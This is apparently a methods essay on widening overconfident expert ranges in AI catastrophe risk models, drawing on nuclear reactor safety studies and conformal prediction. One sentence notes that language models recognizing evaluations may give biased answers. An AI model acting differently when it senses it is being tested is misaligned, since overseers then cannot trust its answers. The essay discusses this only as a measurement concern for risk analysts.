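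Jackson and colleagues consider partial validation more promising and underexplored. Some parts of a risk model can be checked against observed results even if no catastrophe happens. In an uplift trial, for example, researchers randomly give some novices access to an AI system and compare their performance on a task with that of novices without access. Before the trial ends, an analyst can write down the model's range for the result, then check whether the result falls inside it. The analyst needs to do this check before using the data to update the model, because the trial can't test a model that already includes its results.

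### Seed questions for AI catastrophe

Cooke and Goossens argue that if a question is suitable for expert judgment at all, related measurements must exist, and the analyst can make seed questions from them. Their best seed questions closely resemble the quantities of interest. To estimate how far predicted water levels would be off in extreme floods, more than 3.5 meters above the baseline, they asked experts about milder floods of around 2 meters. Seed questions worked less well for a panel on space debris. The experts had to estimate how many pieces of debris entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986, but they had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, while the real numbers fluctuated.

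For AI risk, the easiest seed questions to find are about benchmark results due within a few months, such as the next major model's score on a hacking test. These questions have clear answers, but they test knowledge of AI progress, and an expert who predicts the results well may know little about criminals. Counts of incidents and insurance claims are closer to the model's inputs, although the figures can be incomplete and it is often unclear whether AI played a part. Results of uplift trials are closest to the estimates that experts supply, but there are few trials.

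An analyst could ask many questions about a single trial, such as how many novices complete each step and how long they take. But the answers would not be independent, because an expert who overestimates the novices will be wrong about every step. Cooke and Goossens had this problem in their flood panel, where several measurements tested the same estimate. They therefore counted 47 seed questions as ten when comparing the experts' scores with those in other panels.

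Language models can answer hundreds of seed questions cheaply, but only questions that resolve after the models' training data ends are a fair test. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the models estimating the risk are built in much the same way as the systems they are assessing. As models get better at recognizing evaluations, their answers may become biased in ways that seed questions don't reveal.

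### Whether calibration carries over

Analysts can rarely check whether good scores on seed questions predict good scores on the questions that matter, but researchers could do so for the Dutch office-rent panel. The seed questions were about published rent indices, and a year later the researchers also learned the actual rents of the properties that the client managed. When those rents were included, the best expert's accuracy score rose from 0.33 to 0.82, while the equally weighted panel's score fell from 0.056 to 0.005. The best expert's calibration carried over to the client's properties, but both sets of questions were about office rents.

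All available seed questions differ greatly from AI catastrophe. Rae and Alexander conclude that experts' risk judgments plausibly deserve special weight only when they concern well-understood, local causal mechanisms. Even insurance underwriters, who regularly see data on death rates, estimated them only slightly better than laypeople did.

By this standard, some inputs of an AI risk model are much easier to judge than others. Whether a piece of malware would get past a particular detection program depends on a local mechanism, and engineers can test similar cases. How many groups would attempt an attack with a new AI system depends on motives, policing and publicity, and no established theory explains how these interact. An expert's calibration on the malware question is therefore weak evidence that her range for the number of groups is well calibrated. Analysts should score calibration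 separately for the two kinds of input rather than report one figure for the whole model.

Failing seed questions is stronger evidence about a panel's calibration than passing them, because overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty. If a panel's ranges are too narrow for next quarter's benchmark scores, they are probably also too narrow for an unprecedented attack. A panel that passes may only have had easier questions. If an input has no related measurements, Cooke and Goossens advise the analyst to settle for a more modest goal, such as surveying what experts believe.

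## How to correct distributions that are too narrow

Analysts can widen a range after an expert has given it, ask the question in a way that produces a wider range, or report bounds instead of a single distribution. The best corrections are based on the same expert's errors on similar questions. Without such a record, analysts have to judge how large the correction should be. Corrections that reactor analysts have proposed or used would raise the 95th percentile in the four-factor example from 9 times the median to either 22 or 73 times.

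### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry faced this problem first. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was a pioneering attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor core melt. No commercial reactor had suffered one, so the analysts combined failure probabilities for the parts of the system, and many of those probabilities came from expert judgment. They stated that the final probability was uncertain by a factor of 5.

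After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed its error bounds were "greatly understated". They judged a factor of 5 too small and declined to name a better figure. Among other problems, the study had too little data, lacked a good way to quantify common-cause failures, and extended results from two reactors to about 100 without estimating the added uncertainty.

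Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the study's method for estimating the chance that three neighboring control rods all fail "boggles the mind". A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion tries, which the study used as its lower bound. For an upper bound, it assumed that whenever one rod fails, there is a 1% chance that they all do, which gives one in a million. It then assumed a lognormal distribution between the two bounds and took the median, one in a billion. With a normal distribution, the median would have been close to one in a million.

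They accepted expert judgment in principle, pointing out that racetrack odds are subjective probabilities and match race results remarkably well over time. They also accepted the lognormal distribution where the study had data, since they thought it was unlikely to be wrong there by more than a factor of two or three. The distribution's shape mattered most where the analysts had almost no data to fit it to.

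In January 1979, NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie told Congress that the commission accepted the findings and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still supported wider use of risk assessment, and it let its staff use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

The industry disagreed about the direction of the error. EPRI calculated that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, but that its mean was most likely 12 times too high, and that it could have understated the risk by a factor of just under 4 at most. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study with the operating record of reactors in the US, the rest of the world and the US Navy. It concluded that the study could not have understated the uncertainty by more than a factor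 of 4.

EPRI had an interest in a low estimate, but its figures illustrate the danger of widening a distribution without correcting its median. Suppose the distributions are lognormal and the factor of 13 applies to the ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles. If EPRI was right about both the median and the width, the correct 95th percentile was only about a tenth of the study's. An analyst who corrected the width but kept the study's median would have raised the 95th percentile more than threefold, moving it further from the correct value.

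### How much reactor analysts widened

Several later reactor studies reused the failure rates from the Reactor Safety Study but broadened their distributions to compensate for experts' overconfidence. The usual method was to treat the stated 5th and 95th percentiles as the 20th and 80th. This assumes that a range the experts were 90% sure of has only a 60% chance of containing the true value.

Martz (1984) tested the practice of widening experts' distributions in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*. He used an empirical Bayes method, which estimates the spread between experts from the data instead of assuming it. In one case, he could justify widening the distribution only enough to treat the 5th percentile as the 12th. In another, the popular widening method gave a distribution more than 100 times as broad as his.

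The argument continued for at least two years. Apostolakis (1985) discussed Martz's paper in *The Broadening of Failure Rate Distributions in Risk Analysis: How Good Are the Experts?* Cooke published a critique of the empirical Bayes method in 1986, and Martz responded.

The difference between 12% and 20% is large once a model multiplies its inputs. In the four-factor example, each expert gives a range from a third of the median to three times the median. The table gives the product's 95th percentile and mean as multiples of its median:

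| How the analyst reads the ends of each range | Implied coverage | 95th percentile | Mean | Chance of exceeding 100 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th and 95th percentiles, as stated | 90% | 9 | 2.4 | 0.03% |
| 12th and 88th | 76% | 22 | 5.7 | 0.7% |
| 20th and 80th | 60% | 73 | 30 | 3.9% |
| 25th and 75th | 50% | 212 | about 200 | 7.9% |

A developer who will release a system only if the chance in the last column is below 1% would release it under Martz's reading but not under the popular one. His 12% came from one set of failure rates, so neither 12% nor 20% is a general rule.

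The NRC has since used a correction of this kind as one check among several. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NRC, 2008) reports a panel's estimates of how often reactor pipes of different sizes break. The analysts tested how the results changed when they corrected for the panelists' overconfidence and when they changed the distributions' shape, the correlations and the pooling method. The pooling method had the largest effect. Averaging the panelists' distributions gave much higher means and 95th percentiles than taking geometric means did, and the NRC declined to recommend one set of estimates for every use.

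### Corrections based on past errors

Instead of choosing a percentage, an analyst can measure how wrong similar estimates have been. Shlyakhter proposed doing this in three steps:

1. Collect old estimates that came with a stated uncertainty and whose true values are now known. Divide each error by the stated standard deviation.
2. Plot how often the errors exceed one, two, three or more standard deviations, and find the value of u that best fits the plot.
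3. Use that u to widen the new ranges.

This u, a measure of how far stated uncertainties fall short, is about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for forecasts of population and energy use. The table gives the number of stated standard deviations that a range must extend on either side of its center:

| Desired coverage | Normal curve | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
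| 95% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| 99% | 2.6 | 5.7 | 12.8 |

With u = 3, a 90% range must be 3.7 times as wide as under a normal curve and a 99% range 5 times as wide, so no single multiplier can correct the whole distribution. Reactor analysts who moved the percentiles but kept the lognormal shape left the far tail too thin if their experts' errors followed Shlyakhter's pattern. Shlyakhter ruled out a normal curve with a larger standard deviation because it fit the physical measurements so poorly.

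If an expert says that a quantity could be three times higher or lower, the corrected 90% range extends by a factor of about 8 in each direction with u = 1, the value for physical measurements, and about 60 with u = 3. The popular reactor method gives a factor of 8.6, so at the 90% level it widens the range about as much as the correction with u = 1.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. Lawyers in a case about pollution from a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, asked for repeat measurements of soil samples. The errors in about 200 pairs of measurements were distributed much like those in nuclear physics.

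The choice of data set matters a great deal, as the difference between factors of 8 and 60 shows. Shlyakhter advises using the one most similar to the new estimates, but accepts that the available records are usually only partly relevant. The forecasters gave low and high values without saying how sure they were, so he assumed they meant a 68% chance that the truth lay between those values. If they meant a higher chance, they were even more overconfident than he calculated.

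He recommends that analysts first calculate the uncertainty by a standard method, then apply the correction as a separate, visible step so that others can reverse it. Where possible, he prefers that experts allow for past overconfidence themselves rather than leave this to decision-makers.

### Recalibrating individual experts

Shlyakhter's method gives every expert the same correction. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, estimate a separate correction for each expert from her answers to questions whose answers are now known. If she gives a 5th percentile L, a median R and a 95th percentile U, the corrected values are

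- median: R* = β × R
- 5th percentile: L* = R* − a × (R − L)
- 95th percentile: U* = R* + b × (U − R)

The factor β moves the center, while a and b stretch the two sides of the range. An expert who needs no correction has all three factors equal to 1. The analyst starts with vague beliefs about the factors and updates them with Bayes' rule, so the result also reflects uncertainty about the correction. Outside the corrected range, the method adds tails that fall off exponentially.

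One test of the method used Cooke's space-debris panel. One expert estimated how many tracked objects entered orbit in each of 26 years, but 18 of the true values fell outside his 90% ranges. His medians were about two and a half times too high. The typical estimates of his three factors were β = 0.41, a = 2.1 and b = 7.7. For the next year he gave percentiles of 572, 712 and 865, which the method changed to 2, 335 and 1,490.

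A second version of the method treats the experts as members of one population, so each person's record also affects the corrections for the others. An analyst can therefore correct the judgments of a new expert who has answered no test questions. If a new member of the debris panel gave percentiles of 400, 450 and 500, the corrected values would be 38, 417 and 1,202.

This version suits AI risk panels, which rarely have time for many seed questions. But the corrections from the debris panel should not be applied to other panels. The first expert's medians rose every year while the true counts jumped between 12 and 823, so his record on that question may be a poor guide to his calibration on others. Similarly, a correction based on questions about AI benchmarks might be far too large or too small for estimates of how criminals behave.

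Another flaw in the debris example that matters for risk models is that the method stretches ranges on a linear scale, so a large correction can push the low end below zero. Clemen and Lichtendahl deal with this by moving any probability below zero to exactly zero. For positive quantities, an analyst could avoid the problem by stretching the range on a logarithmic scale instead.

### Conformal prediction for language models

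Language models can answer hundreds of test questions cheaply, which makes a simpler correction possible. Conformal prediction widens a model's ranges by the amount that would have worked on past questions. Epstein and colleagues do it as follows:

1. Ask the model for ranges on n questions with known answers.
2. Record how far each answer lies outside its range. The score is negative if the answer lies inside.
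3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For 90% ranges, pick the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that amount to both ends of every new range.

Suppose an analyst scores 19 test questions by how many powers of ten each answer fell outside its range, and the 18th-smallest score is 1.4. The analyst then extends each new range by 1.4 powers of ten at both ends, so a range from 1,000 to 100,000 becomes about 40 to 2.5 million.

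Hobor and colleagues instead widen each range in proportion to its original width. They divide each error by the width of the stated range and pick a high value, q, from the resulting scores in the same way. The new range is the model's best guess plus or minus q times the stated width. Their q was typically between 2 and 5, which makes the new ranges four to ten times as wide as the old.

| Correction | Stated level | Coverage before | Coverage after |
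|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, fixed amount (average of three small models) | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| Conformal, proportional (eleven models) | 95% | 9–44% | Close to 95% in most groups |
| Ranges built from the model's own probabilities (GPT-4o-mini) | 99% | 64% | 90% |

Wider ranges are less informative, so coverage alone doesn't show that they are better. Epstein and colleagues also scored ranges by adding their width to a penalty for missing the answer, so a lower score is better. Conformal prediction cut the score for 99% ranges by more than half, so the extra coverage outweighed the extra width by this measure.

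The method guarantees coverage only if the new questions are exchangeable with the test questions, meaning that nothing distinguishes the two sets except chance. A question about an unprecedented AI-assisted attack differs from any question with a known answer, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Even when the guarantee applies, it holds only on average across questions, so a model's ranges could be too wide on easy questions and still too narrow on the hard ones that dominate a risk estimate.

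High percentiles also require many known answers. Hobor and colleagues suggest at least 15 for each model and subject, but 15 is too few for 95% ranges, because the rule uses the 16th score. The minimum is 9 answers for 90% ranges, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With only the minimum, the correction depends entirely on the worst miss.

Conformal prediction also widens the range around a biased center without correcting the center. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of people have some health condition, with a range from 14% to 22%, when the true figure is 40%. With q = 3, the new range runs from zero to 42%. It contains the true figure, but correcting the model's tendency to underestimate would have produced a much more useful range.

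Epstein and colleagues propose another correction that doesn't require questions with known answers. The analyst asks a model for the same range many times, then takes a low percentile of the lower ends and a high percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the right range if, as their "perception tunnel" theory holds, each answer comes from a random slice of a well-calibrated distribution. The method can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

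### Better questions

There is less need for correction if experts give better ranges to begin with. In the format Murray and colleagues use, experts give a range first and then state their confidence in it, so they don't have to imagine a 5th percentile. An expert who gives a range of a factor of three and says she is 60% sure of it has produced the same distribution as the popular reactor correction, without anyone adjusting her answer. She may still overstate her confidence, but the analyst can check this by comparing her stated confidence with her success rate on seed questions.

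Another format divides the possible values into bins and asks for the probability of each one. In the experiment by Seaver and colleagues, a similar format cut the share of true answers that fell outside 98% ranges from 34% to 5%, although participants may have picked up clues to those answers from the values the researchers chose. In a risk model, nobody knows the answers in advance, and an analyst who sets the top bin too low will steer the experts toward small harms. The bins should therefore extend well beyond anything the analyst expects, with an open-ended bin at the top.

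A third approach is to ask for a 50% range and build the rest of the distribution from it. If people's 50% ranges contain the truth about a third of the time, as Alpert and Raiffa found, the analyst can multiply the width by about 1.6 to get a true 50% range and by about 3.8 to get a 90% range, assuming a normal curve. For positive quantities, the analyst should do this on a log scale. Suppose an expert's instinctive 50% range for the number of capable attackers is 50 to 200. The corrected 50% range is then about 34 to 300, and the 90% range is about 7 to 1,400. If an expert has already widened her range to allow for overconfidence, this method would correct it twice, so the analyst should ask for her first instinct.

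Experts also find small probabilities hard to judge, so the panelists in the NRC's pipe-break study estimated ratios to a base case instead. A review published by the NRC praised this method and the panelists' training on practice questions from almanacs. In an AI risk model, an expert could estimate how many times more attackers there would be with AI than without it. If the baseline is uncertain by a factor of 3 and the ratio by a factor of 1.5, their product is uncertain by a factor of 3.2. This prevents the range with AI from being narrower than the baseline range, a mistake that helped make AI seem to reduce risk in two of SaferAI's scenarios.

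None of these methods removes overprecision completely. Clemen and Lichtendahl cite a review of five studies in which training improved people's ranges but never eliminated the bias. They add that experts do better on questions like those they meet in their work, and sometimes on questions about frequencies. But a single unprecedented event may have no similar cases to count.

### A separate estimate for extreme harm

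Widening an expert's range stretches the kind of harm she had in mind, but a catastrophe may work differently. Suppose she thinks an attack would cause between $1 million and $9 million of damage, and the analyst fits a lognormal distribution. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that the attack spreads to other companies and does 1,000 times as much damage, which her range doesn't cover. The table compares two corrections:

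| | Chance above $90 million | Chance above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Range as stated | 0.00002% | Practically zero |
| Ends read as the 20th and 80th percentiles | 0.5% | 0.0004% |
| Separate 0.5% chance of spreading | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Both corrections give the same chance of damage above $90 million, but their chances of damage above $1 billion differ by a factor of more than 1,000. An analyst who has only the widened range would miss the possibility that matters most. It is better to ask separately whether an attack could spread, how likely that is and how much damage would follow. The answers will be uncertain and probably overprecise too, but stating the chance of spreading, rather than hiding it in the tail of a curve, lets other people examine it.

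### What widening can get wrong

In the four-factor example, the popular reactor reading raises the mean from 2.4 times the median to 30 times. The increase comes from the analyst's assumption about width and from the lognormal's unlimited tail, and no expert said anything that supports such a high mean.

Widening the distribution while keeping its median fixed would raise the 95th percentile from 9 to 73 times the original median. Keeping the mean fixed instead would lower it to 5.9 times the original median. The analyst therefore has to know whether the expert was estimating the median or the mean before widening the distribution.

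Widening a distribution can also produce impossible values. SaferAI's range for the chance of collecting the files in a ransomware attack is 75% to 95%. Stretching it on an ordinary scale by the popular reactor factor gives about 65% to 105%. Stretching the logarithm of the odds instead gives 55% to 98%. Counts and damages also have limits, such as the number of companies that use a piece of software, and the analyst should cap the distribution at those limits.

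A blanket correction is unfair to careful experts. Suppose the right range for some quantity is a factor of 9 either way. One expert gives exactly that, and another gives a factor of 3. The popular correction widens the second expert's range to a factor of 8.6, which is nearly right, but it also widens the first expert's to a factor of 73. If two analysts apply the correction in turn, each unaware of the other, the second expert's range becomes a factor of 66.

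Experts may also respond to the correction. The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1971 that if an expert suspects you of adjusting his judgments, you may both be on "the escalator to perdition". He might narrow his ranges because he expects you to widen them, and you might then widen them further. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, but they believe most experts would prefer to be well calibrated. Telling experts about the correction in advance and showing them their corrected ranges would at least mean they don't have to guess how their judgments are being adjusted.

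These objections are mostly about how to widen the ranges. Leaving them unchanged also means assuming that they contain the true value exactly as often as the experts say, and the record gives little support for that.

### Bounds instead of a single distribution

For cases like the control rods, where data are scarce and theories disagree, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to carry bounds through the calculation instead of giving a single number. The bounds have to be narrow enough to be useful. Lewis and colleagues dismissed the study's figure of one in a trillion as absurdly low.

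An AI risk modeler can run the model at several plausible widths. If the experts' 90% ranges could contain the truth anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time, the chance of exceeding 100 times the median in the four-factor example is between 0.03% and 7.9%. If a decision depends on whether that chance is below 1%, the modeler can't tell from these bounds.

The analyst can then work backward to find how often the ranges would have to contain the truth. In this example, they must do so at least 73% of the time for the chance to be below 1%. Whether they do is a much easier question to discuss than the right value of σ, and seed questions can help answer it.

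In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends supplementing probability with two other measures, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since a third of the sides you have seen have stars. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know, and that information is lost if you report only 1/3.

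For AI risk, an expert would divide her confidence among three possibilities: that a catastrophe will happen, that it won't, and that she doesn't know. One group of forecasters gave a 25% probability of extinction. That figure could stand for a split of 25%, 75% and 0%, or for one of 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. In the second case, the expert has almost no evidence either way, and the plausibility of a catastrophe, which is all the confidence she hasn't assigned to "it won't", is 99.7%.

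An analyst can also discount an expert who may be unreliable. If the expert assigns 20% to catastrophe and 80% to safety, but the analyst considers her only 30% reliable, both figures are multiplied by 0.3. This leaves 6% on catastrophe, 24% on safety and 70% unassigned. Belief in catastrophe is then 6%, and its plausibility, which includes the unassigned 70%, is 76%. Unlike widening the distribution, discounting doesn't require the analyst to choose the shape of a tail, because the missing confidence stays unassigned.

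But the 30% is as much a judgment as any widening factor, and an overprecise expert will probably understate how much she doesn't know. Combining experts who contradict each other is also difficult. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses one suspect and a witness who is 75% reliable accuses another. Multiplying the two gives a 60% chance that both are reliable, which is impossible if there was only one killer. The standard method, Dempster's rule, discards that 60% and scales up the rest, so belief in the first suspect's guilt rises from 20% to 50%. AI experts disagree at least as sharply, and discarding their disagreement would lose much of what the survey found.

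Lohn accepts that ordinary probability often works for cyberattacks, which are common enough to count, but sees the greatest need for alternatives in existential risk. Belief and plausibility are therefore most useful alongside a quantitative model, for inputs with hardly any evidence.

### Declining to give a number

Some analysts prefer not to quantify such inputs. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts could contribute to catastrophes as AI improves. For war between great powers and for terrorism, they write the risk as a product of factors, such as attempts, success and severity, and judge in words whether smaller conflicts would raise each factor. For loss of control over AI, they only describe possible causal pathways, because they think the mechanisms are too speculative and that writing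 the risk as a product would create "false precision".

Kempkey and colleagues warn that their verbal ratings express confidence in the direction of a change, not its size, so an increase rated "highly likely" could be tiny. Using such ratings avoids a distribution that is too narrow, but they can't show whether a risk exceeds a limit or how it compares with the cost of preventing it. Readers who have to judge either will supply their own numbers, probably with less care than an elicitation would take.

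Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts with inadequate data still use the structure of a risk model to find the sequences of events that lead to an accident, and state the limits of their knowledge without pressure to quantify everything.

### A procedure for analysts

An analyst who suspects that a model's ranges are too narrow could take these steps in order:

1. **Record the original answers.** Save each expert's estimates from before any group discussion, and find out whether the central figure is a mean, a median or a most likely value.
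2. **Test the experts.** Use seed questions that resemble the model's inputs, with separate sets for technical questions and for questions about human behavior. Check whether the misses point to narrow ranges or to a biased center.
3. **Find the inputs that matter.** Widen each input in turn, then all of them together, and see whether the decision changes. If it never does, no precise correction is necessary.
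4. **Ask again about the inputs that matter.** Use bins, ratios to a baseline, or a range followed by a confidence level. Ask separately about any mechanism that could make the harm far larger than usual.
5. **Choose a correction that fits the evidence.** With dozens of relevant answers from the same source, use conformal prediction or individual recalibration. With only a few per expert, estimate the correction for the whole panel. With none, use past errors in similar forecasts, and treat the result as a range of possible corrections.
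6. **Correct the center first, then the width.** Work on a log scale for positive quantities and on log odds for probabilities, and respect known limits. Apply each correction only once.
7. **Rerun the model with shared causes included.** Use several widths and at least two ways of pooling the experts.
8. **Publish the results with and without the correction.** Give the exceedance probability at each width, and the lowest coverage at which the decision would still stand. If the experts have not shown that they can reach that coverage, treat the decision as unsupported and either collect better evidence or choose a precaution that doesn't depend on the estimate.
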